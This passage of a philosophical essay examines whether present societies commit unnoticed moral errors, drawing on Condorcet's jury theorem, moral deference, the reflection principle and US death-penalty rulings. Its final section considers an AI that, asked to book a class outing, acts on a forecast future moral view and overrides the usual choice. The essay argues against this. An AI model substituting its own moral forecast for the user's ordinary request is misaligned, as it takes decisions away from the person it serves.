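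Even if Williams's 54% is right, it doesn't identify which practice to give up. If we knew for certain that at least one of the 15 was catastrophic, and the practices were independent, the chance that any particular one was catastrophic would rise from 5% to only about 9% (0.05 / 0.54). It is consistent to think that each practice is probably acceptable and that at least one of them probably isn't. A person or an AI that responded by rejecting all 15 would mostly be rejecting acceptable ones.

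### Whether progress has left fewer errors

Perhaps earlier generations have already found the worst moral mistakes. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that societies have moved towards liberal values, by which he means moral equality, respect for individual dignity and opposition to gratuitous violence and coercion. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Slavery became illegal in every country, and the share of countries that are democracies rose from zero in 1800 to about half. Huemer doubts that these changes are a random walk, because they fit a single outlook, have kept the same direction for centuries and have reached nearly every society.

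He explains the trend by a human capacity to work out some moral truths by reason, as people do in mathematics. A few people are slightly less biased than their neighbours and recognise some moral truths that their society misses. They tend to argue better and have more influential jobs, so opinion shifts, and the next reformers start from there. John Locke, for example, defended tolerance of other religions but not of atheists. Once people had accepted this, tolerating atheists was a smaller step.

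If Huemer is right, 5% may be too high for practices that many generations have examined. But reformers who see only a short way ahead will leave some mistakes uncorrected, and Huemer expects further progress. His account supports much more confidence that people were right to give up slavery than that no current practice should be abandoned. Williams can accept this, since he agrees that the Romans made real progress.

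One of Huemer's examples fits the survey evidence badly. He treats the condemnation of adultery as an evolved bias that is softening, because religious law once prescribed death for adultery and people now treat it as grounds for divorce. The penalties have softened, but Americans condemn affairs as widely as they did in 2001, and disapproval grew in the global surveys.

### Judging the past by the present

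Huemer's history looks like progress to people who already hold liberal values. In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) imagines a sceptic who points out that anyone who accepts the views of their own time will find earlier views further from the truth. A Spartan warrior or a Virginia planter would have found the values of 2026 further from the truth than their own.

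Williams also relies on present values when he says that past societies were blind, but doubting those values doesn't clear present societies of error. If people now are right about slavery, many earlier societies were gravely mistaken, which is Williams's premise. If they are wrong, his conclusion that present societies are mistaken follows directly. Such doubt does more damage to Huemer's argument, which requires the changes in moral views to be improvements.

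Schwitzgebel suggests a test that doesn't require knowing which values are correct. Researchers would describe each culture by, say, 26 numbers between −1 and +1, where +0.8 on one scale might mean that the culture strongly values racial equality. If values drift at random, trends should run in both directions and no position should be hard to leave. If societies approach moral truth, cultures should tend to move toward certain positions and stay near them. For example, a culture might move from −0.6 to −0.4, −0.1, −0.2 and then +0.2, and settle once it got near the correct value.

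Schwitzgebel's test would take centuries of data, which nobody has. Surveys since the 1980s have found that different societies tend to move in similar directions on the same issues, which is hard to explain by independent random drift. But societies would also move together if they were all responding to something other than moral truth, such as television or rising incomes. The test could therefore rule out random drift without showing that moral truth explains the changes.

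### If there is no error to find

Williams writes for moral realists, who think some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes. Anti-realists deny this, and relativists hold that moral claims are true only relative to a society's or a person's standards. If no standard exists beyond a society's own, its basic values can't be mistaken, and a reversal just replaces one standard with another.

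Williams replies that some Nazis probably sincerely believed they were improving the world, and that their lives were still moral disasters. This will mostly persuade people who already lean towards realism, because relativists can use their own standards to condemn those Nazis.

Even if relativism is true, a moral consensus can rest on factual mistakes or misapply the society's own principles. Some antisemites, for example, supported genocide because they falsely believed in a Jewish conspiracy. People who reject moral realism can also still believe in moral progress. The book *Moral Teleology* defends moral progress while denying that realism can account for it.

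Someone undecided about moral realism can lower her estimate of the risk. If she gives anti-realism a 30% chance, and thinks Williams's 54% applies only if realism is true, she would put the chance of an ongoing catastrophe at about 38%.

### Causes unrelated to truth

Even if there are moral truths, they may have had little to do with past reversals. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* (Hassan, 2019) lists other ways people come to agree. Speakers can win arguments through charm or good looks, and listeners may go along with the majority for fear of standing out. In a 1936 experiment by the psychologist M. A. Sherif, people in a dark room saw a spot of light move in different ways, but their descriptions grew more similar when they had to speak in front of the group. Rulers can also make agreement profitable. Islamic states gave non-Muslims a reason to convert by taxing them,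 and later generations came to hold the new norms sincerely.

Huemer answers that such pressures might explain one reform in one country, but it would be a great coincidence if they had pushed views on slavery, war, torture and women's suffrage in the same direction almost everywhere. Hassan replies that a single social function could explain the whole pattern. Nietzsche thought that equality spread because it protected the weak from the powerful, and if so, people would keep extending it to new areas for the same reason. Hassan thinks a possible alternative explanation is enough, and doesn't try to show that Nietzsche was right, because realists need evidence that sound reasoning produced the agreement.

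Others think moral change has better explanations than the discovery of moral truth. In *Explaining historical moral convergence*, Hopster (2019) argues that anti-realism explains the historical data better than Huemer's realism does. *Testing Moral Progress*, a post on Overcoming Bias, argues that growing wealth explains changes in values much better than gradual learning of moral truth does. It also questions whether moral opinion varies any less across the world now than it did thousands of years ago. If it doesn't, moral views have changed without converging.

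There is very little direct evidence on whether reasoning produces moral progress. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (Rehren and Blunden, 2024) examines the case that moral progress happens because large numbers of people reason their way to better views. The most developed theory of this kind relies on experiments about killing one person to save five. In these experiments, reading first about a killing by direct physical contact shifted people's ratings of a less direct case by half a point on a seven-point scale, a much smaller change than deciding that slavery is unjust.

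The historical evidence is no better. Suppose people learned more about the lives of a mistreated group and attitudes to the group improved. Rehren and Blunden explain that, to show the knowledge caused the change, researchers would need evidence that the same individuals first learned more and then changed their attitudes. They would also have to rule out common causes, such as prosperity or pressure to conform. Even then, sympathy rather than reasoning might have produced the change. Rehren and Blunden know of no historical case with the necessary data.

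They don't conclude that reasoning has no effect. They also set aside its indirect influence, where a few people reason and the rest follow out of conformity or respect for prestige. Huemer's account of influential reformers relies partly on this influence, so their criticism only partly applies to him.

If causes unrelated to truth drove the reversals, whether a view won or lost isn't evidence of whether it was right. For example, Figueroa and Fouka's finding that industrialisation gave power to people who already disliked slavery helps explain why abolitionists won, but it doesn't show whether they were correct. This weakens Huemer's optimism more than it weakens Williams's disjunctive argument, which doesn't depend on why people changed their minds.

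### The parallel with science

Philosophers of science have long debated a similar argument, the pessimistic induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* covers the best-known version, by Larry Laudan. In 1981 he listed theories that had been successful but false, such as the phlogiston theory of chemistry and the caloric theory of heat. He claimed there were about six such failures for every highly successful past theory that still holds up. On a common reading, his argument implies that present theories are probably false too.

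One objection is that Laudan hand-picked his cases. Mizrahi instead collected 124 theories and drew 40 at random. Scientists still accepted 72% of the 40, had abandoned 15% and were debating 12%. Nobody has drawn such a sample of moral views. Gallup's list is about the closest thing to one, but it covers only 25 years.

Peter Lewis raised a different objection, that a long list of successful but false theories doesn't show that success is a bad test of truth. Suppose that every true theory succeeds and so do 5% of false ones. If only one theory in 50 is true, 29% of successful theories are true. If half of all theories are true, the figure is 95%. The test is equally good in both cases, but when false theories are very common, many of them pass it.

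The parallel fails here because morality has no agreed counterpart to successful prediction. Defenders of current science can say that its theories predict more than the old ones did, and so won't turn out to be mistaken as those did. Hassan adds that scientists who disagree about a hypothesis usually agree on what evidence would settle it. People who disagree about morality also disagree about how much weight to give thought experiments or empathy. It is therefore harder to argue that present moral views won't turn out to be mistaken as earlier ones did.

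Huemer thinks the two cases are more alike than this. He knows the age of the Earth only by trusting his society's experts, even though the experts of most past societies were wrong about it. He thinks he can similarly trust his culture's rejection of slavery, because a reliable process produced it. But people can check that scientific methods work without already knowing the age of the Earth, and nobody has done an equivalent check on the process behind moral opinion.

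In another respect, Williams's claim is easier to defend than Laudan's because it is much weaker. If 72% of a society's moral views were correct, it would be false to say that most were mistaken, but the other 28% could easily include a catastrophic mistake.

### Responses to expected moral revolutions

Moral opinion will probably keep changing whether or not Williams is right, and philosophers disagree about how people should respond now. In *The Normative Significance of Future Moral Revolutions (New Paper)* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2022), Danaher introduces a paper in which he and Hopster identify eight responses and endorse none of them. They analyse how the responses depend on certainty about the coming change, on whether the aim is to revise beliefs or actions, and on ethical and metaethical assumptions.

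Eating meat shows why these distinctions matter. If people knew that their great-grandchildren would condemn it, they could look for the reasons now and begin converting farms away from livestock. If they knew only that some present moral view would be rejected, they would have little reason to single out meat. The forecasting record suggests that people are in the second situation much more often.

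Lowering one's confidence that eating meat is permissible makes sense only if future people are likely to know better. People can prepare for a change in moral opinion without assuming this. A government could plan for the end of factory farming because it expects voters to demand it, even if it thinks they will be wrong. Relativists could do the same, although they wouldn't treat future disapproval as evidence that present views are mistaken.

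### Moral inquiry and policies that are easy to change

Williams's own response is practical and meant for people who don't know which view is wrong. He sees limited use in guarding against each catastrophe separately. Someone who is unsure whether animals matter can stop eating them, but a country that may be fighting too many foreign wars or too few has no safe option. Money spent on conservation can't also feed the hungry, and nobody can guard against an error nobody has thought of. Doing as little as possible is also risky, because failing to help could be the catastrophe.

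Williams therefore recommends investing in whatever would make an unknown error easier to find and correct. Finding it takes science as well as ethics. If killing self-aware animals is wrong, someone still has to discover that dolphins are self-aware and which nets kill them, and then tell fishermen or legislators. Because the undiscovered catastrophe may be as bad as slavery, he thinks the search could justify sacrifices as large as those made in a war, including lower living standards and less privacy, if there were reason to believe they would work.

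Correcting an error requires savings, adaptable infrastructure and laws that people can change. Williams's main cautionary example is the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861 to stop the southern states from seceding. If the states had ratified it, the federal government could never have abolished slavery. The amendment was an attempt at value lock-in, which means freezing a society's present values so that they are unlikely to be corrected later. Williams prefers sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless people who have lived with it choose to keep it.

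Danaher objects in Philosophical Disquisitions that inquiry and flexibility carry their own moral risks. If people are prone to certain moral errors, a freer exchange of ideas could spread those errors faster, and a society that changes easily can follow a bad revolutionary as readily as a good one. Constitutions are hard to amend partly for this reason. Williams concedes that extreme measures taken in the name of progress might need to be reversed later.

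Danaher's objection is strongest against the war-scale sacrifices, which would burden people heavily and might be hard to undo. Sunset clauses are much less burdensome, but putting one in a law against slavery would be reckless. Lawmakers could reasonably make a few protections very hard to repeal and let most other policies expire unless renewed.

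## How much evidence present agreement gives about what is right

Wide agreement could be good evidence for any particular moral view, even though a society can be badly wrong without knowing it. Someone who asks ten strangers the way to the station and gets the same answer from nine has good reason to follow it. Whether a moral poll deserves similar trust depends on how the people in it came to agree.

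### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for trusting a majority goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. In 1785 he proved a theorem about groups voting on a question with one right and one wrong answer. The theorem assumes that all voters have the same chance of being right, that this chance is above 50%, and that the votes are independent, meaning that whether one voter is right doesn't change the chance that another is. Under these conditions, larger groups are more likely to reach the right answer by majority vote, and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows.

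Suppose three people are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, slightly more often than any one of them. With 101 such people, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

Applied to a moral poll, the theorem gives implausibly high confidence in the majority view. Suppose 700 of 1,000 respondents call a practice permissible, and each respondent has only a 51% chance of being right. If the odds that the practice is permissible start out even, each answer of "permissible" multiplies them by 0.51/0.49, and each opposing answer divides them by the same amount. The surplus of 400 answers raises the odds to (0.51/0.49)^400, or about 9 million to one. The same reasoning would make it virtually certain that Americans were right to disapprove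 of interracial marriage in 1958 and right to approve of it in 2021.

Agreement is weaker evidence when people's judgments aren't independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that even a secret ballot doesn't guarantee independence. Voters who never influence each other still share evidence, language and concepts, so when one is wrong the others are more likely to be wrong too. People who grow up in the same country also learn much of their morality from the same religions, laws and schools. If the answers of any two respondents have a correlation of just 0.1, the average of 1,000 answers is about as noisy as the average of ten independent ones (1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.1)). A seven-to-three split among ten people gives odds of only about 1.2 to one that the majority is right.

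Imitation also makes agreement weaker evidence. In one model, each voter either copies an opinion leader or judges for themselves. Suppose that each of 100 followers has a 50% chance of copying the leader, and that everyone's own judgement, including the leader's, is right 60% of the time. About 80% of the followers will be right when the leader is right, but only about 30% when the leader is wrong, in which case the majority is almost certainly wrong too. The group is therefore right about 60% of the time, no more often than the leader alone. In a very large group, however, the majority will overrule a mistaken leader as long as fewer than one voter in six copies, because more than five-sixths then judge for themselves, and 60% of five-sixths is half the group.

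Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a more realistic version of the theorem, in which circumstances sometimes mislead most voters but more often help them. In this version, the majority of even a very large group is right only about as often as circumstances are helpful. If the way a society raises people points them in the right direction on 80% of moral questions, the majority will be right on about 80% of them. On the other 20%, polling more people makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

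Agreement is better evidence when people reached it independently. For example, the approval of cooperation that Curry and his colleagues found in 60 societies is stronger evidence than the same approval in 60 villages of one country. Slaveholders who agreed that slavery was permissible shared a financial interest as well as an upbringing, so the agreement of a thousand of them was hardly better evidence than the opinion of one. Debate makes people's judgements less independent by giving them the same information, but it also gives each person more to base a judgement on. A consensus that has survived open argument is probably better evidence than one that nobody has discussed.

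The theorem also requires a right answer that doesn't depend on the vote. Moral realists believe there is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that people who think societies construct moral facts can also use the theorem, provided the society constructed those facts before the vote.

### Taking other people's word on morality

Some philosophers think there is something wrong with basing a moral belief on what others think, even if the others are reliable. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) imagines someone wondering whether it is permissible to eat meat. Nobody would object if she took a friend's word that animals can suffer, but it seems odd for her to take the friend's word that eating them is wrong without hearing any reasons. Hills calls a moral claim that comes without reasons "pure moral testimony". A poll result is much the same, since it reports what many people believe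 without giving their reasons.

Sarah McGrath also wrote about this oddity in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009). The puzzle is why anyone should hesitate to trust moral testimony if it's a way of gaining knowledge. Hills answers that moral understanding matters as well as knowledge. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it in her own words and judge similar cases. A person who has only heard that eating animals is wrong may have no idea what to think about oysters. She also can't act for the right reasons. In Hills's view, a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but his action has no moral worth.

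In *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference*, McGrath (2026) defends a similar explanation, that people who purely defer can't do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. She argues that this explanation handles cases involving artificial moral advisers better than accounts based on authenticity.

Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, argues that deferring to someone else's moral judgement is sometimes a duty, because people are morally required to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal. Suppose a manager's judgement about fairness is right 70% of the time and a colleague's is right 90% of the time. If she ignores the colleague whenever they disagree, her overall risk of acting wrongly is three times what it would be if she deferred. Enoch agrees that deference seems "fishy", and explains this by the emotions that go with moral judgement. Someone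 who defers may be moved only by the thought that the act is wrong, and not by the victim's suffering, as a good person would be.

Hills accepts that some people should defer. In an example she discusses from the philosopher Karen Jones, Peter is committed to opposing sexism but is bad at recognising it, and should have taken women's word for which men were sexist. Hills concludes that deferring is usually less than ideal but not always unacceptable. Others doubt that the unease about moral deference needs much explanation. Sliwa points out that some of the standard examples involve people who don't know whether it is wrong to kill the innocent, and that this ignorance is what seems troubling. McGrath reports that Williamson (2025) attributes the unease to a parochial preference for autonomy.

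Most of this dispute is about what people lose by deferring. It doesn't show that other people's moral opinions are poor evidence. Someone can treat a poll as evidence and still look for the reasons behind the majority's view.

*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains the oddity of moral deference by comparing it to deferring to someone who is no better placed to judge than oneself. Most poll respondents fit that description. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that a peer's conclusion deserves as much weight as one's own. On that view, 700 peers who agreed would outweigh anyone's own judgement. But if all 700 got their view from the same source, weighting them equally counts that source 700 times.

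The problem would be worse if testimony were the only foundation of justified moral belief, as Jones (2025) suggests it may be in *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?*. Everyone's moral beliefs would then rest on what other people had told them, and independent agreement would be very hard to find.

### What an expected reversal adds

If a view is likely to lose its majority, that may be a reason to doubt it now. To see how strong a reason, let r be the chance that the view reverses within some period, such as 50 years. Let e be the chance that it is mistaken if it does reverse, and m the chance that it is mistaken if it doesn't. Then

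chance that the view is mistaken = r·e + (1 − r)·m

With r = 0.2, e = 0.7 and m = 0.05, the result is 0.14 + 0.04 = 0.18. It falls to about 0.08 if r is 0.05 and rises to about 0.38 if r is 0.5. These inputs are illustrative. The 0.2 for r is close to the 18% of measured survey trends that would overturn an 80% majority within 40 years, but no survey measures e or m.

The table keeps m at 0.05 and shows the chance of error for different values of r and e.

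| Chance of reversal (r) | e = 0.05 | e = 0.3 | e = 0.7 | e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 6% | 8% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 10% | 18% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 18% | 38% | 48% |

The formula is equivalent to m + r(e − m), so the chance of reversal matters only if e and m differ. If they are equal, as in the first column, even a 50% chance of reversal is no reason for extra doubt. That column suits someone who thinks moral opinion changes for reasons unrelated to truth, while one further to the right suits someone who thinks it changes mostly because people learn. With r at 0.2, raising m from 0.05 to 0.15 adds eight percentage points to the result, because the view probably won't reverse.

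Famous reversals such as the abolition of slavery are weak evidence for a high e, because people who hold the new view will nearly always think the old one was wrong. Issues where opinion has swung back and forth are a better check. American support for the death penalty, for example, has fallen, risen and fallen again since the 1930s. Unless the right answer also changed, at least one of those swings was away from it. This is a reason not to set e near 1 for every issue, but it doesn't show how much lower e should be.

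In *Axiological Futurism*, Danaher proposes a systematic study of how human values will change and how they should change. Research on the first question could improve estimates of r, and research on the second could improve estimates of e. But Danaher aims to map the range of values that future societies might hold, so that people can plan for several possibilities, and he doesn't expect precise forecasts. He answers the objection that people are trapped in their own moral outlook by comparing the work to that of historians and anthropologists, who describe outlooks they don't share.

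Danaher also acknowledges that predictions about values can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. If people hear that a view is doomed, some may abandon it to avoid being on the losing side, while others may organise to defend it. If a moral view was reversed because people believed a forecast, the reversal would be poor evidence that the old view was mistaken.

### The reflection principle

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for how people should use their own expected future opinions. His reflection principle can be written as

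P_now(A | P_later(A) = x) = x

If a person supposes that she will later give a claim a probability of x, then on that supposition she should give it a probability of x now. Her present probability should therefore equal the average of the probabilities she might have later, weighted by how likely each one is. If she is equally likely to end up at 90% or at 30%, she should be at 60% now.

One argument for the principle is that people who violate it can be guaranteed to lose money. Suppose a person gives claim A a probability of 60% today but knows that she will give it 80% tomorrow. A bookmaker can buy a ticket from her today for 60 cents that pays $1 if A is true, and sell it back to her tomorrow for 80 cents. Each price seems fair to her at the time, but she loses 20 cents whether or not A is true.

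The principle fails when the future self is a bad guide. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, discusses a drug that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone about to take it shouldn't start believing now that she can fly. Van Fraassen (1995) says most of the critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who knew he would lose his judgement when he heard the Sirens.

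Briggs's solution is to apply the principle strictly only to people who are certain that they will respond rationally to true evidence. Everyone else should subtract the distortion D that they expect:

P_now(A | P_later(A) = x) = x − D

For example, suppose a magician will announce the result of a coin toss, and you know that you will believe him completely. You are 90% sure that he knows the result, and if he doesn't, he has an even chance of guessing it. If you suppose that he will convince you the coin landed heads, you should now be 95% confident that it did, so D is 0.05. In *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, Spohn (2023) also limits the original principle to learning and other improvements, and adds a separate principle for forgetting and other changes for the worse.

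Applying the principle to a society's future opinion is a further step, because future people are not one's future self. Suppose someone is sure that people in 50 years will be 90% confident that eating meat is wrong. If she expects them to have learned more about animals' minds and weighed it well, she should be about 90% confident herself. If she expects cheap meat substitutes to make condemnation easy, and thinks this will inflate their confidence by 30 points, she should be about 60% confident. A convenient view can still be true, since the manufacturers who petitioned against slavery also had little to lose, but it could have spread without good reasons.

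Deciding how much distortion to expect can be the hardest part. Briggs imagines an agnostic who is considering a doctorate at a university where the professors think it is acceptable to choose one's beliefs. She thinks she will probably come out believing in God. She should move towards belief now if the university would teach her to notice evidence she has been missing, but ignore the prediction if it would only lower her standards. A more accurate forecast of what she will believe doesn't help her decide which of these is true. Similarly, a more accurate forecast of a society's morals wouldn't help us decide whether the society had noticed new evidence or lowered its standards.

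### The puzzle of predictable change

The reflection principle implies that rational people can't expect their own beliefs to move in a particular direction. If they knew that good evidence was going to make them more confident, they would be more confident already. Yet the direction of some moral change is predictable. Strimling and his colleagues, for example, correctly forecast the direction of American opinion on most issues. If there are good reasons for such a change, reasonable people should already have changed their minds. Predictable drift therefore suggests either that people are slow to learn now or that something will distort their judgement later.

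Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, finds a similar pattern in politics, where people's beliefs often evolve in ways that standard theories of rational updating rule out. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, provide a related test by showing that a rational person's beliefs move, on average, only as much as her uncertainty falls. They measure movement by the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty by p(1 − p). A belief that goes from 50% to certainty moves by 0.25 and removes 0.25 of uncertainty. One that swings between 40% and 60% adds 0.04 of movement each time without reducing uncertainty, so many such swings suggest overreaction to weak evidence. Applying the test to moral change would require asking the same people for probabilities repeatedly, which ordinary opinion polls don't do.

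A predictable shift in a poll doesn't always mean that anyone is being irrational. Majorities can change as younger generations replace older ones, without anyone revising a belief. An observer may also know more than the people observed. A teacher can predict that pupils will come to believe that 97 is prime, and the pupils aren't irrational for not believing it yet. But someone who knows the forecast, trusts it, and expects good reasons to cause the change has no excuse for waiting to change their mind.

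Dorst has another explanation of predictable changes in opinion, which *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* criticises. For example, a young man may be undecided about two political claims and have no reason to think they are connected. He knows that nearly everyone who becomes politically opinionated accepts both claims or rejects both, so he can predict that he will come to think they are either both true or both false. According to that critique, Dorst holds that such changes can be rational if the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that people can't be sure what they should conclude from it. If Dorst is right, predictable moral change needn't indicate slow learning or distortion.

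Slow learning fits at least part of the history of British slavery. Brown found that unease about slavery was common long before anyone campaigned against it, so many people had a reason to object but did little about it. Over short periods, though, the puzzle is less serious than it looks, because the size of the changes was barely predictable. Strimling's forecasts for 2021 were barely more accurate than assuming no change.

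### How the US Supreme Court uses agreement and trends

Danaher notes that judges in some American constitutional cases have wanted to be on the "right side of history". *The Right Side of History and Higher-Order Evidence* (2018) treats such appeals as higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well people have judged the evidence they already had. In its death penalty cases, the US Supreme Court has developed a more formal way of using trends.

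The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution bans "cruel and unusual punishments". In *Trop v. Dulles* (1958), four justices wrote that its meaning should come from "the evolving standards of decency that mark the progress of a maturing society". The Court later adopted this approach. To identify those standards, the Court looks mainly at state laws and jury verdicts, and then applies its own judgement. Three cases show how it combined the number of states on each side with the direction in which state laws were changing.

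| Case | Punishment at issue | States that ruled it out | Recent change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002) | Executing people with intellectual disabilities | 30 of 50, including 18 of the 38 with the death penalty | 16 more death penalty states ruled it out after 1989 | Unconstitutional, 6–3 |
| *Roper v. Simmons* (2005) | Executing people for crimes committed before they were 18 | 30 of 50, including 18 of the 38 with the death penalty | 5 states abandoned it after 1989 | Unconstitutional, 5–4 |
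| *Kennedy v. Louisiana* (2008) | Executing people for raping a child who survived | 44 of 50, including 30 of the 36 with the death penalty | 6 states authorised it from 1995 | Unconstitutional, 5–4 |

In 1989 the Court had allowed the first two punishments. In *Atkins*, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the number of states that had since changed their laws mattered less than "the consistency of the direction of change". The trend was weaker in *Roper*, but the Court still relied on it, along with the rarity of such executions.

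In his *Atkins* dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia objected that 18 of 38 death penalty states, or 47%, banning the execution of people with intellectual disabilities couldn't be a national consensus. He also gave little weight to the direction of change, because nearly every death penalty state had allowed these executions before the trend began, so almost any change had to be towards banning them. And he thought the new laws were too recent to show that the change would last.

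Scalia excluded the states that had no death penalty. In *Roper*, he compared counting them to including the Amish in a poll about electric cars. He was right to exclude them if the question is whether offenders under 18 deserve an exemption from a punishment that adults face, because those states have expressed no view on that. But they should count if the question is whether executing juvenile offenders is acceptable, because they reject all executions. Even with them included, only 60% of states agreed with the Court in *Atkins* and *Roper*, short of the 70% that counts as a consensus here. Only *Kennedy* meets that threshold, with 88%. A count of states also gives Wyoming as much weight as California, so it doesn't measure what share of people agree.

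Other dissenters objected to different parts of the evidence. In *Atkins*, Chief Justice William Rehnquist criticised the majority for citing opinion polls, foreign practice and the views of professional and religious organisations, and argued that only legislation and jury verdicts should count. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who had joined the majority in *Atkins*, dissented in *Roper*. She pointed out that change had been slower this time and that two states had recently passed laws setting the minimum age at 16.

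In *Kennedy*, the recent trend was towards more executions. The Court said that the handful of new laws didn't show a consistent change, and it left open how much weight a trend towards harsher punishment would deserve. Changes in five states had been enough to support the Court's conclusion in *Roper*, but those states had moved towards the majority of states, while the six in *Kennedy* had moved away from it. In the formula above, a trend helps to estimate r, the chance that the older view will lose. Concluding that the older view is wrong also requires a high e, and to speak of "the progress of a maturing society" is more or less to assume that e is high.

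In 1977 the Supreme Court banned the death penalty for raping an adult woman, and many legislators took the opinion to rule it out for raping a child as well. Justice Samuel Alito argued in his *Kennedy* dissent that the small number of states allowing it for child rape was therefore weak evidence of what people thought was decent. Many legislatures may have been responding to the same opinion rather than judging the question independently.

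The Court's rulings also affect the evidence it would need to correct them. Once the Court rules a punishment unconstitutional, states can't carry it out, so their legislators have less reason to vote for it. Florida in 2023 and Tennessee in 2024 still passed laws allowing the death penalty for child rape, and supporters hoped these laws would lead the Court to reconsider *Kennedy*.

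## How far an AI should follow present agreement in what it says and does

An AI can defer to a moral consensus to different degrees in what it believes, says and does, so it can have good reasons to act on a consensus that it isn't sure is right.

Suppose 80% of a country's adults think it is acceptable to keep elephants in zoos, and a good forecaster sees a 60% chance that most will think it unacceptable within 30 years. A teacher asks an AI whether keeping elephants in zoos is wrong. Later she asks it to choose and book a class outing without checking with her, and classes usually go to the zoo.

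### Four policies

| Policy | What the AI believes | What it tells the teacher | What it does alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | Keeping elephants in zoos is acceptable, because most people think so | It's acceptable | Books the zoo |
| Act conventionally, discuss freely | Whatever the arguments and evidence support | Its own assessment, with reasons and doubts | Books the zoo, and may mention the concern |
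| Present the range of views | Possibly the same, but it keeps this to itself | What each side thinks and why | Needs some other rule |
| Act on the expected future view | Keeping elephants in zoos is wrong, because most people will come to think so | It's wrong | Books a museum |

Presenting the range of views works in conversation, but here the AI has to decide whether to book the children a trip to the zoo. The teacher has asked it not to hand the choice back to her, so it needs a default, and the obvious one is what people usually do. Three of the four policies therefore lead to the same booking and differ mainly in what the AI says.

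An AI that acts on the view it expects people to hold in the future can end up avoiding something it thinks is probably acceptable. For example, it might forecast a 60% chance that the present view on keeping elephants in zoos will reverse. If that view has a 70% chance of being mistaken if it reverses and a 5% chance if it doesn't, the formula for moral error gives a 44% chance that the practice is wrong. The AI would still avoid the zoo, because it has confused the most likely future opinion with the most likely truth. It would book the zoo if the forecast dropped to 40%, but moral forecasts are rarely accurate enough to justify such a sharp switch.

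### Reasons to defer even if the majority is wrong

The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that designers shouldn't try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. People hold many reasonable but conflicting moral views, and even someone who had found the true theory couldn't expect to persuade everyone by evidence and argument. A powerful AI that followed the theory would therefore impose it on people who reject it. Gabriel looks instead for principles that people with different outlooks can each accept for their own reasons, which John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. For example, one person may support human rights because they believe life is sacred, and another because they see rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state.

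This argument is about legitimacy, and it supports majorities less than it might seem to. An 80% majority still outvotes a fifth of the population. Gabriel also thinks designers may need to stop AI from assisting with oppressive practices, even widely supported ones. And he wants a consensus to be stable, meaning that people still endorse its principles after seeing them in practice. A view with a 60% chance of losing its majority may well fail that test. Legitimacy is therefore a good reason for an AI not to impose its own view about elephants on the teacher, but a weaker reason to tell her that the majority is right.

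Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* that none of three ways of giving an AI its values gives a controversial answer enough justification or political legitimacy when reasonable people disagree. The three are crowdsourcing the values, training on people's ratings of the AI's answers, and writing down principles for it to follow. Public consultation about written principles is still small in scale. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI describes pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules, and it admits that these studies don't yet reflect a broad range of perspectives.

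Legitimacy also depends on who makes a decision. The teacher asked the AI to choose an outing, not to decide whether zoos are wrong. If the AI departs from the usual choice because it predicts that moral views will change, it decides the moral question for her.

Another reason for deference is that a model repeats its mistakes across all its users. Suppose 1,000 schools each have their own human planner, and each planner has an independent 10% chance of adopting a misguided moral rule. About 100 schools would adopt one, and people could compare them with the other 900. If all the schools instead use one model with the same 10% chance of error, there is a 90% chance that none adopts a misguided rule and a 10% chance that they all do. The average number of schools with a misguided rule is the same, but the shared model makes it far more likely that every school has one. A model that follows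 a mistaken majority also repeats a mistake, but mostly one that people were already making.

An AI can also talk itself into an unusual moral conclusion too easily. Suppose that only one in 100 of the unusual moral conclusions it considers is correct, and that it finds the arguments convincing for 90% of the correct conclusions and 10% of the incorrect ones. A conclusion it finds convincing then has only about an 8% chance of being correct. Users can increase this risk by leading the AI, one plausible step at a time, to whatever they want it to accept.

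But an AI advising a planter in 1750 could have dismissed the case against slavery on the same grounds. It helps to consider what the AI would do if it accepted the unusual conclusion. An argument for refraining from something common, such as owning people, is usually less risky to follow than an argument for doing something that nearly everyone condemns.

### How deference could slow reform

The main argument against deference is that it could contribute to value lock-in. In *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, Kenward and Sinclair (2021) argue that this could happen without anyone intending it. People have more trust in machines whose moral judgements match their own, so companies have a commercial reason to build in prevailing values. People also like to hand over hard moral decisions. Even some non-religious Jews ask rabbis to make medical decisions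 for them. The more people rely on machines for such decisions, the less chance reformers have to influence them.

Kenward and Sinclair compare the result to English employment law, where rules written for masters and servants stayed in force after that relationship had ended. They also worry that a machine's approval could ease people's consciences. Someone who claims to care about the environment but flies every month might feel better about it after consulting an "ethical" travel assistant that reflects what most people do.

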